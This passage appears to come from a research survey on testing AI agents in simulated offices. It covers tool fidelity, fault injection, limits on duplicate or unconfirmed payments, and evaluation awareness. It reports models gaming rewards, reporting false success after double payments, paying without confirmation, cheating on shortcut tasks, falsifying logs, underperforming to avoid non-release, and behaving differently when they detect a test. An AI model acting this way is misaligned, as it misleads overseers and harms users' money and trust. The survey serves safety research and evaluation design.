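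In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last answer from real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often each type of misbehaviour occurred in the replacements and compared this with the rate after the new model's release. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

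That number makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay as it was with the previous model. But it was better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half.

The simulation's least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulated setting on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The model and the kind of conversation were the same as in live use, so any difference had to come from the setting. The setting caused most of the largest errors. If the simulated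 setting had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The setting includes both tools that keep state and technical differences in how the model generates its answers, so the factor of 21 doesn't measure the effect of bad tools alone. The data also exclude OpenAI's coding agent and all traffic from other companies' software, where most of the work is done with tools. An office assistant makes more calls than a chatbot, and each reply affects the next call, so a simulation has more chances to go wrong. Williams and colleagues name making tools realistic as a central obstacle, though they report promising first results with simulated tools for agents inside OpenAI.

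Neither company study tests whether simulated tools rank different developers' models correctly by safety, and the little evidence available suggests caution about such rankings. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all rankings are identical. The four benchmarks gave 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average. The benchmarks measure different dangers, and a model may really handle some better than others. Still, a model's coming first in one simulated office is weak evidence of how it would rank in another.

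### What simulated tools leave out

Simulated tools usually leave out the features that make real ones inconvenient to work with. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes its omissions unusually explicitly. Its imitations of well-known web applications look like the originals and have the same main functions, but they have no sign-in, use only made-up data that stay within the session, and never contact an outside server. Simple substitutes with fixed behaviour replace features such as live notifications, sharing between accounts and payments.

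For the office assistant, this would remove several situations that matter in live use:

| Missing from the simulation | What the developer doesn't find out |
|---|---|
| expired logins and refused permissions | whether the assistant stops, asks or looks for a way around |
| delays and lost replies | whether it pays twice |
| limits on requests | whether it gives up halfway through a batch of invoices |
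| stale data | whether it trusts a balance from yesterday |
| other people | what it does when the supplier answers, complains or sends a corrected invoice |

Some of these gaps make the agent look better than it is, and others hide good behaviour, such as asking for help when a permission is missing. It is therefore hard to predict whether a benchmark as a whole will overrate or underrate the agent.

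A few researchers keep one real service because they can't imitate it well enough. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests that imitate most tools locally but connect to a real workspace in Slack, the messaging service. The tests also include plenty of unrelated data, as a real company's systems would. Both choices make the tests more realistic, but if an agent leaks a file, it leaks it into an actual Slack workspace. Using a separate workspace with invented employees and no outside members would limit the damage, and replacing Slack with an in-memory adapter would prevent it.

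Simulated people are at least as hard to get right as simulated tools. *GAUGE* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the model playing the user and kept the agents, tasks and scoring rules the same. The average score was 0.32 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user and 0.21 with GPT-5.4, because the two simulated users led the same agent into different conversations. A difference of this size could easily exceed the difference between two agents that a developer wants to compare, so both agents have to face the same simulated user.

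The most dangerous difference between a simulated tool and a real one is a wrong reply that looks right. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a simulated database that misled the agent in four ways. A search in an unfamiliar format returned no matches instead of an error. A misspelled field name was ignored, so the agent received the whole database with no sign that its filter had failed. Every request about a portfolio returned the same plausible figures. Because the records were stored in the order they were created, a broad search always returned the fifty that complied best with the rules, and the agent could not reach the unsuitable ones.

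The last fault made the agent look incapable of one kind of misbehaviour that the study was supposed to measure. No test caught it, and the researchers found it only when they searched for ways the simulation might be protecting the agent. They had to invalidate six pilot runs and discard another 45, and a script now runs 15 checks for such faults. In the simulated office, the developer should likewise try to pay a forged invoice by hand before testing the assistant, to make sure that the tools allow it.

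### Recorded replies from the real service

A developer who builds a simulated tool from its documentation will miss rules that the documentation doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues measured how much recordings of the real tool help, using Lark, an office platform with calendars, messages and documents. People wrote valid calls to its tools, and a language model turned these into invalid ones with missing fields, wrong types, values out of range or contradictory arguments. Wang and colleagues sent all the calls to the real service from test accounts and recorded the replies. A language model then wrote a program for each tool that imitated the recorded replies.

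To test the result, they replayed 50 real calls to 14 tools. Half of the calls had originally succeeded and half had failed. Before each replay, they restored the data the real service had held at the time of the original call, so that a missing calendar entry, for example, couldn't cause a false mismatch.

| How the tool was built | Valid calls wrongly refused | Invalid calls wrongly accepted | Agreement with Lark |
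|---|---|---|---|
| From documentation only | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 58% |
| From recorded calls | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 94% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so the tools based on documentation were hardly better than chance. A simulated bank of that quality would refuse half of the assistant's correct payments and let a third of the faulty ones through. The gain from recordings is large, though 50 calls to one platform is a small sample. But even at 94% per call, if mismatches were independent, all the replies in a run of ten calls would agree with the real service only about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). Agents may also make stranger calls than the ones Wang and colleagues recorded.

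*ClawsBench* (2026) uses recordings of real requests and replies to check existing simulated tools. These are coded imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, each with its own database. The comparison exposed 11 recurring types of bug in the imitations and 65 peculiarities of the real services. It covers both the form of a call's reply and the changes the call makes. For a payment tool, the changes matter more, because a correctly formatted receipt is of little use if the balance is wrong.

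Playing back the recordings themselves works much less well. In the MIRAGE experiments, methods based on fixed recordings passed at most 7% of the scenarios, although they often got the form of the reply right. Like any stub, a recording of `get_balance` returns the same balance even after later payments. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a compromise for training agents. Fixed rules reject bad calls and inject occasional errors, a language model trained on 241,949 real exchanges answers the valid calls, and a store of earlier replies avoids generating them again. The store is best suited to tools whose answers don't depend on what the agent has done. For `get_balance`, the harness would have to discard the stored reply after every payment.

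Recording also requires somebody to use the real service. This is harmless for a calendar, but to record how a bank handles a duplicate payment, the developer has to make one. They could make it from a test account or between two accounts belonging to the same firm. A few dozen supervised calls of this kind are much less risky than thousands of calls by an agent.

### Deliberate faults

Recordings made while the tools were working normally contain few timeouts. To test how an agent handles failures, the developer has to cause them deliberately, for example with the unreliable version of `pay_invoice`. Researchers call this fault injection.

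The faults injected in an experiment determine what it can find. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out a mix of 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% exceeded request limits and 15% connection failures. Incomplete, unreadable and empty replies make up the remaining 10%, so the agent receives a clear message that something went wrong in nine cases out of ten. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, also inject faults such as week-old data. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios; the best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. Most failures were silent, meaning that the agent accepted a wrong result and carried on confidently. A test with mainly obvious errors would have missed many of these failures.

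*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) treats silent faults separately, replacing a correct result with one that is plausible, well-formed and wrong. It generates faults from a fixed seed so that methods can be compared under matching conditions. The chance of a fault applies to every step, which puts long tasks at a disadvantage. At 10% per step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one fault, so its score isn't directly comparable with that of a two-step task.

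Tool faults can lower agents' scores a great deal. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools that produced temporary, recurring and permanent faults. Across 1,350 combinations of task and condition, the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. However, many of the faults were permanent, and some tasks, such as paying an invoice, are impossible if the required tool never works. The best an agent can do then is report the failure, but a score for completing tasks penalizes that report along with real mistakes.

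*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks, using 22 types of disturbance based on problems that developers had reported or earlier studies had documented. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, tool errors by about 30%, and misleading information about which tool to choose by about 40%. A benchmark that varies users' wording but keeps its tools free of errors and misleading information therefore leaves out most of the difficulty.

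Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no tool errors. This closed about 27% of the gap that tool errors cause, compared with training the same model on clean tasks. They measured the gain with injected faults, so it may be smaller or larger with live services.

Fault injection can weaken containment if it relies on the real tools. AgentCheck first runs the agent with real tools and records their replies. When it repeats the run with a fault, it answers matching calls from the recording, but if the agent changes course, its new calls go to the real service. This will happen often, since the fault is meant to test whether the agent changes course. That is acceptable for a weather service, but for payments the developer should put an in-memory adapter behind the recording.

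The scoring needs as much care as the tools. In AgentRobustBench, the first call returns an error such as a timeout, and a model gets full marks if it then repeats the correct call. Retrying is right for `get_balance`, but an assistant that had learned to retry `pay_invoice` in this way would score well in the benchmark and pay INV-17 twice if the first payment went through but its confirmation was lost.

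## Experiments on limiting calls and holding back effects

Whether an agent repeats a payment depends mainly on whether it can find out what happened to the first one. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes when they could look up the outcome immediately. The rate was 56% when the first request was still on its way and 74% when the network had delivered the request twice. Offering an operation identifier with every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because agents use identifiers when the tools offer them. The choice of harness barely mattered. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported success, so a developer can't rely on the agent's closing message to find double payments.

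### How often models repeat calls or invent tools

Models also repeat calls when no confirmation is missing. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that choose one call at a time with agents that plan all their calls in advance. On two question-answering benchmarks, Gemini-3-Flash working step by step repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks, often after an error or an empty result. With a search tool that returned only its top result, the rate reached 66.9%. Planning ahead reduced the rate to 1.9% on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other, usually without loss of accuracy. Planning ahead is harder for the office assistant, which can't plan a payment before it has read the invoice.

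In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a model called Jev-1.13.0 picked the right tool in all 200 cases of a selection test, with two to four tools per case. But in longer tasks it often repeated the same action in the same situation. Counting only the third and later times as repeats, Jev repeated itself in 44 of 134 household tasks, 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks. It failed 30, 61 and 44 of these, respectively. Repeats made up 88% of all steps in the failed map-reading tasks. They may be a symptom of being stuck as much as a cause of failure, so stopping them won't necessarily make the task succeed.

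Calls to nonexistent tools are harder to count, because researchers define them differently. *StateMirror* (2026) reports "hallucinated" tool calls in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, including 32.3% of the runs that solved their task. The term seems to cover any call based on a wrong assumption about the environment, not only calls to invented tools. In its selection measure, *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats choosing a nonexistent tool and choosing an existing tool that is wrong for the job as the same error, although a list of permitted names would stop only the first.

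*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) isolates the problem better by giving models requests that need a tool, but offering either no tool or an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The resulting rate measures behavior when the right tool is missing, which may be rare in normal use. It also includes answers with made-up tool output. A call check can't catch those, because a sentence claiming that the bank has confirmed a payment is ordinary text, not a tool call.

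Checking whether a named tool exists still has to be separate from checking whether the agent is permitted to call it. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that systems for restricting tools usually make decisions only about known tools, so a call to an invented one may never reach them.

### Blocking repeated calls

Refusing a repeated call prevents its effect but doesn't stop the model from proposing it again. *DeLoop* (2026) tests a blocker that refuses exact repeats and returns the earlier result with a warning. The language model Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. The model's success rate hardly changed. The blocker saved no tokens because the model still had to write every refused call, and token use rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900 per task.

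Training the model to avoid repeats worked much better. The share of tasks with a repeated proposal fell to 13.6%, the average number of steps fell from 15 to 4.67, and token use fell to 12,700 per task. Adding the blocker to the trained model stopped most of the remaining repeats with almost no extra overhead. A developer who can't retrain the model can still use the blocker to prevent a second payment, but it probably won't help the assistant finish more tasks.

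A much smaller model gave a similar result. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes an agent with half a billion parameters that ended in a loop in 29% of runs with a standard harness. An instruction not to repeat calls reduced this to 17%, and a ban on repeats reduced it to 12%. When the harness banned repeats and also kept the failed call's wording out of the conversation, the rate fell to 4%. Restarting with a clean conversation raised it to 67%. The ban didn't improve task success, partly because 18% of the model's actions were prose where the harness expected a call. The percentages match 24 runs per condition, so the difference between 17% and 12% is one run.

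*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) proposes a gentler measure than a ban, which is to warn the agent after three consecutive identical calls instead of two. Waiting for the third call gives the agent a chance to correct itself first. The warnings reduced the cost of interaction in several conditions, but the evidence is preliminary.

### Three rules based on what a tool does

A ban on repeats treats `get_balance` and `pay_invoice` alike. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, instead give each tool in a simulated office one of four labels. A pure tool only computes something from its arguments, a read tool looks at data, and a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later. A destructive tool does something nobody can take back, such as deleting data, moving money or sending an email. Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent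 and which data it reads and changes. A run is safe under their definition if the agent follows three rules:

1. It makes a destructive call only after the user has confirmed its proposal.
2. It never repeats a write that isn't idempotent.
3. It reads the relevant data before changing them.

After the run, the test program replays the calls and compares them with the tools' declarations, so it needs no judging model. Because this check comes after the run, the experiment tests how well models follow the rules, not what happens when a harness enforces them.

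Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, did not reliably follow the rules stated in its prompt. In 498 office tasks it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation and completed about 53% of the tasks. After training on examples from the same office, it completed 99% and stopped breaking the rules. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested it on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The training raised its success rate there from 74% to 83%, but unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds also rose from 7 to 24. Every trained version paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item. If the user then objected to the wording of the answer, the model paid again.

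The models had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive actions in general. Adding each tool's label to its description only reduced the unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19, a drop that could be due to chance. These results are a good reason to enforce the confirmation rule in the harness, where it applies to a new payment tool as soon as the developer labels it.

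The experiment doesn't show how much harm confirmation prevents, because the simulated user approved every proposal it recognised, even one about the wrong item. One trained version deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 tasks, a mistake that a real user might have caught. Asking can also leave tasks unfinished. When the user had said in advance that there was no need to ask, the untrained model completed only 32% of the cancellation tasks, compared with 96% or more for the trained versions.

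### One call per reply or several

Kovalenko and Redchych also compared making one call at a time with making several dependent calls in one turn. When calls share a turn, one can refer to the result of an earlier one, for example by using the identifier of the first event found. The harness determines the order from these references and from the data each tool reads and changes. A destructive call still requires the user's confirmation in an earlier turn.

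| Tasks | Success with several calls per turn | Success with one call per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Office, familiar tasks | 99.4% | 100% |
| Office, including new kinds of task | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| Online shop | 79.0% | 77.9% |

The figures are for one trained version of Qwen3-4B. The success rates are nearly the same, but on the familiar tasks, allowing several calls per turn led to 41% fewer turns with calls, 25% fewer requests to the model and 23% fewer input tokens. Limiting this model to one call per turn would therefore require about a third more requests and 30% more input tokens.

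Limiting agents to one call per turn may slow them down much less if they rarely issue several calls at once anyway. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 published runs by Claude and Codex agents on long programming tasks. The average run had 242 turns and 266 calls, and fewer than 10% of turns contained more than one call. Tools ran for 9,315 seconds per run, and running calls from the same turn in parallel saved only 54 seconds, or 0.6%. Requiring one call per turn would have added at least 24 turns to the average run, about 10%.

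For the office assistant, limiting only payments to one per reply, and not reads, should avoid most of this cost.

### Refusing calls that come out of order

A payment may be acceptable only after the user has approved the invoice, and a list of permitted tools can't express this condition. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may select a new version of a program and send live traffic to it, but has to record a review in between. Their system starts with a task description that the user has approved. When the agent creates a subgoal or changes its plan, the system checks that the new plan stays within the approved task, and it checks again before each effect.

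Zhu and Wang tested this with 48 pairs of workflows. Both workflows in a pair started from the same state with the same tools, but one stayed within the task and the other drifted outside it. All the checks they compared allowed the 48 legitimate workflows to finish. A list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifting workflows reach a forbidden state. A check that also considered earlier and planned actions prevented all forbidden states but let 11 drifting workflows finish, most of which used unapproved resources or relied on an outdated approval. The full system stopped all 48 drifting workflows. They constructed these workflows to contain the violations their system checks for, so the score shows that the system works as intended but doesn't measure how often agents drift.

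They also connected the system to the code that runs tools in AgentDojo and τ-bench. At each step, this code sent a case identifier and the number of the next operation to a local program, the broker. The broker refused any operation that was out of order and translated the others into operations registered in advance. All 32 cases, with 258 operations in total, ended with the expected decision. No language model took part, so the test shows that existing agent software can work with such a broker but not whether a model would find another way to complete its task after a refusal. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since checking a new subgoal took a median of 84 microseconds and authorizing an effect took 22.

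Zhu and Wang state several limits of their system. Somebody has to approve a structured description of the task, because the system doesn't derive permissions from ordinary language. It supports only one user with one approved task and controls only effects that pass through it. An agent that keeps making invalid proposals can block its own work. The system also can't reverse anything that has already happened. In the five test cases with a wrong order of effects, the permitted first steps had already run when the system refused.

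### Holding an email in an outbox

To avoid leaving a task half done, the harness can hold back effects until it knows that the whole task has succeeded. An effect that the harness holds in this way is a staged effect, the live-system counterpart of an entry in a process-local sink. Unlike the sink, the harness's outbox can release what it contains:

```
send_email(task, message):
    add message to task.outbox
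    return {status: "queued"}

finish(task):
    if task succeeded:  send everything in task.outbox
    otherwise:          discard task.outbox
```

If the payment of INV-17 fails, the supplier never receives an email announcing the payment. This prevents the premature effects that Trofimov and Novikov catalogue, but the assistant gets a queue notice instead of a real result. If the harness also held back the payment, the assistant would have no receipt number to quote in its email. The harness would have to insert the number when it releases the email, or treat the payment as a separate task that finishes first.

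Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that handles an effect according to whether the harness can undo or delay it:

| Kind of effect | Examples | While the task is running | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | database entry, refundable booking | the call runs immediately | Atomix undoes it, starting with the latest |
| Bufferable | local file, data in memory | Atomix holds the change | Atomix discards the change |
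| Irreversible | email, money transfer | Atomix holds the call | Atomix discards the call |

When the task succeeds, Atomix waits for earlier work on the same data to finish, then applies the changes and makes the calls it has held. Outsiders can see a reversible effect before then, so a hotel may briefly have a booking that Atomix later cancels.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how irreversible effects are handled by running a workflow that sent messages to a real mail receiver. They made the workflow fail in five ways, including a tool error and a timeout, 100 times each, and counted how many of the 500 messages it still sent.

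| Method | Messages sent despite failure |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Undo completed steps afterwards | 400 |
| Restore an earlier state and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix, email correctly labelled | 0 |

In another 500 trials where the message should go out, every method delivered it. Holding back the email therefore prevented unwanted messages without losing wanted ones. Two older methods also let no unwanted messages out, so the result supports holding back effects in general more than Atomix in particular. The main advantage Mohammadi and colleagues claim for Atomix over these two is convenience, since it needs 17 lines of code per tool instead of 30 or 50. The wrongly labelled email shows that the protection depends on whoever describes the tools labelling them correctly.

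Atomix had a less clear advantage in a test of error recovery. GPT-4.1 worked on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench while each call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, it completed 17 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Restoring an earlier state and running again achieved the same result on 16 tasks (53%), while six other methods achieved it on 0–7%. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the competing methods for this comparison, so the published systems that use them might do better.

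Holding back effects can make agents wait for one another. In a simulation with four agents changing the same orders, Atomix prevented all conflicts with no measurable waiting. Locking a whole workflow also prevented all conflicts, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds. A further test combined conflicts, faults and confirmation messages. At a 10% fault rate, 84% of runs with Atomix were free of errors, compared with 67% without protection. Three older methods reached 79–82%, and the difference between them and Atomix could be due to chance.

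### Starting calls early

Some harnesses save time by guessing the next call and running it before the model has finished writing it. For payments, this carries the same risk as starting them before a reply is complete. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao et al., 2026) compares three policies for a system that guesses from the user's earlier calls. The experiments simulated streams of 400 calls to 21 tools, 14 of which had irreversible effects. A guess was wrong when the user wanted something different from last time, such as a payment to another person.

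| Policy | Wrong irreversible actions per stream | Harmless early starts per stream |
|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Run a risky guess only if the requests are similar enough | 40 | 244 |
| Run only tools labelled safe | 0 | 214 |

The strictest policy delays 41 of the 255 harmless early starts (16%) until the model has confirmed the calls. The zero follows from the policy as long as the labels are correct, but the 124 depends on how often the simulated users changed their minds. Song and colleagues' case against relying on similarity is better supported, because it comes from replaying a real benchmark. Some wrong guesses came from requests with a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1, and 33–60% of the wrong guesses would still have run with a threshold of 0.9.

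Staging allows more calls to start early. Yu and colleagues run guessed calls in private copies of a programmer's files and block anything that would send data over the network. The results of a guessed call become visible only if the model makes the same call and the files that the guessed call read haven't changed. This made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 tasks in a command-line benchmark. An audit of 4,010 checks found no case where the system accepted a result it should have rejected. The gain comes from slow tools such as compilers and test suites, so an office assistant whose tools finish in a fraction of a second would benefit little.

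### Which limits have measured support

Operation identifiers have the strongest support, because the experiment tested them with current models and found a large drop in duplicates. The evidence for holding back emails is also good, although it comes from a controlled workflow, not live use. Less experimental support is needed for refusing an unknown tool name or delaying a risky call until the model confirms it, since a call that never runs can't do harm. It is still uncertain how often developers mislabel their tools.

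Blocking identical calls prevents duplicates but hasn't been shown to help agents finish their work, and how many repeats to allow is a matter of judgement. The one-call rule has a measured drawback but no measured safety benefit in these studies. The argument for it is based on reasoning about examples, such as two payments that together overdraw the account. Rules about confirmation and order also have no measured safety benefit, because the simulated user approved everything in one study and no model took part in the other.

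None of these experiments shows how many calls an agent should be allowed. Kovalenko and Redchych allowed 12 turns per task and Mohammadi and colleagues allowed 30 steps in their retail tests, but neither study varied the limit. For the office assistant, the developer could set the limit somewhat above what the longest legitimate job needs, such as the month-end run of sixty invoices.

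## Experiments on whether agents notice that the tools are fake

The simulated office protects the firm's money, but its details can reveal that it is a test. If the inbox holds one message, the supplier's name is "Test Supplier" and every payment clears instantly, the assistant may conclude that no real money is at stake. It might then behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Either way, the developer would misjudge how it will behave at work.

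### Clues in the tools and the data

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent had to keep the crew of a simulated habitat alive. In early experiments, agents inferred that they were in a simulation. Equipment readings were zero on the first watch because the plant had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Agents also treated placeholder names as evidence of a test. The researchers then ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the first watch and made each tool call take a little simulated time. In the 672 episodes they analysed, only three of the agents' reports contained the word "simulation" or a closely related word, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of the three. The researchers add that the corrections changed what agents wrote but can't guarantee that an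 agent believes the habitat is real.

The office assistant's developer could make similar corrections by filling the inbox with months of unrelated messages, giving the account a payment history and advancing the clock between calls. Some clues come from the containment itself, and better data won't remove them. For example, the assistant might try to look up the supplier's website and find that it has no internet connection.

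A set-up that convinces one model may not convince its successor. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), summarizing OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), reports that more capable models more easily spot contradictory tool replies, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. An in-memory adapter at least avoids most contradictions, because it keeps the balance in code.

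### Asking, reading and probing

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, close to the human score of 0.996. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and sometimes the question itself alerted the model. All the models also answered "test" too often.

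Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found the same bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests. They therefore show a judging model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test, and it would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. The measure's weakness is that it depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. If these are all routine programming and the test involves a crime, the judge can pick out the test without noticing anything wrong with the tools.

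Researchers can also read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. *Trilemma* (2026) shows why searching for words like "evaluation" isn't enough. It distinguishes three kinds of remarks: those about how the simulation runs, such as time passing slowly between calls, those saying that the people aren't real, and those about the purpose of the test. An agent may notice that time is passing slowly without knowing what the developer wants to find out.

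A model can also notice that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning, and some providers return only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat stated awareness as a lower bound on the true rate of awareness. The rate at which models recognise a test when asked is probably closer to an upper bound. For models offered only as a service, the true rate lies somewhere in a wide range.

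Anyone with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it is aware of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* probes the internal activity of open models in scenarios where agents could misbehave, because most of these models almost never mentioned a test. Such probes are hard to interpret, since a pattern of activity that appears whenever a text looks like a test doesn't prove that the model has concluded it is being tested.

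Anthropic uses a method of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document it published with the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts and three earlier models in 32–36%, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the card doesn't show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

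Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. This older figure is a count of open statements, and the 43% figure measures something else, so the rise from 13% to 43% doesn't show how much more aware the models have become. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to recognize tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

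### When awareness distorts a result

Recognising a test spoils the result only if it also changes behaviour. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the agent thinks someone is testing it, and *b* the share of live runs in which it wrongly thinks so. Let *u*₁ be the rate of unsafe behaviour when it thinks so and *u*₀ the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, the unsafe rate in the test minus the rate in live use is

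[*au*₁ + (1 − *a*)*u*₀] − [*bu*₁ + (1 − *b*)*u*₀] = (*a* − *b*)(*u*₁ − *u*₀).

The test is accurate if the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test (*u*₁ = *u*₀), or if it suspects one equally often in both settings (*a* = *b*).

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, gives possible values for the second factor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of the others. If awareness caused the entire difference, and the model suspected a test in 60% of test runs but only 10% of live ones, the test would understate the rate of unsafe behavior in live runs by 7.5 percentage points. However, the comparison is between different episodes, and an especially dangerous task might make a model both suspicious and cautious.

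*SayDo* also contains a case where awareness of the test didn't help. A model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse to pour a liquid. It then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and did so.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's model o3 occasionally remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. These remarks influenced how often it misbehaved. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traces the remarks to the training that improved o3's general abilities. During that training, they rose from 2% to 20.6% of runs on alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. A model may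 therefore learn to recognise test scenarios even if its developer keeps them out of training.

The follow-up also counts broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, later training cut this reasoning from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model behaves well for better reasons or has stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. In another scenario, where a high score would keep the model from being released, reasoning about grading rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

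### Changing what the agent believes

To isolate the effect of an agent's belief that it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief without changing the task. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, after comparing how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measures whether an agent heeds warnings it comes across during long tasks. The real situations came from anonymized logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

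All six models did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of the real cases. The models succeeded in 61.3% of the test runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought they had to resist instructions planted by an attacker. A warning in a file can look like a planted instruction. For example, an assistant that finds a note saying that nobody should pay INV-17 before the accountant has approved it might mistake the note for an attack and ignore it.

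Hsu and Arnesen then added statements about the test. Telling the agent only that this was an evaluation did not significantly change the results. Naming the right objective shifted them substantially, and naming a wrong one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. Test runs were matched only approximately to real cases, which weakens the comparison between the two settings but doesn't affect this experiment, because all of its runs took place in the test.

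*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines how often the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests in a safety dataset. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model treated the request in its reasoning as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Combining the two groups into a single rate of "awareness" would hide this difference.

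*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. It used a task with a tempting shortcut and added a sentence at the start telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the sentence added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. This need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result, since the models differ and the added sentence includes what the benchmark measures, which hints at the objective.

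Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across peralice's set of deliberate traps, in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for the next best. But it still exploited the flaws in a task where nobody had planted them. In *SayDo*, the summaries of Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of evaluation awareness. *SayDo*'s tasks were different from peralice's, but a developer who relied on such summaries could easily miss a sensitivity like the one peralice found.

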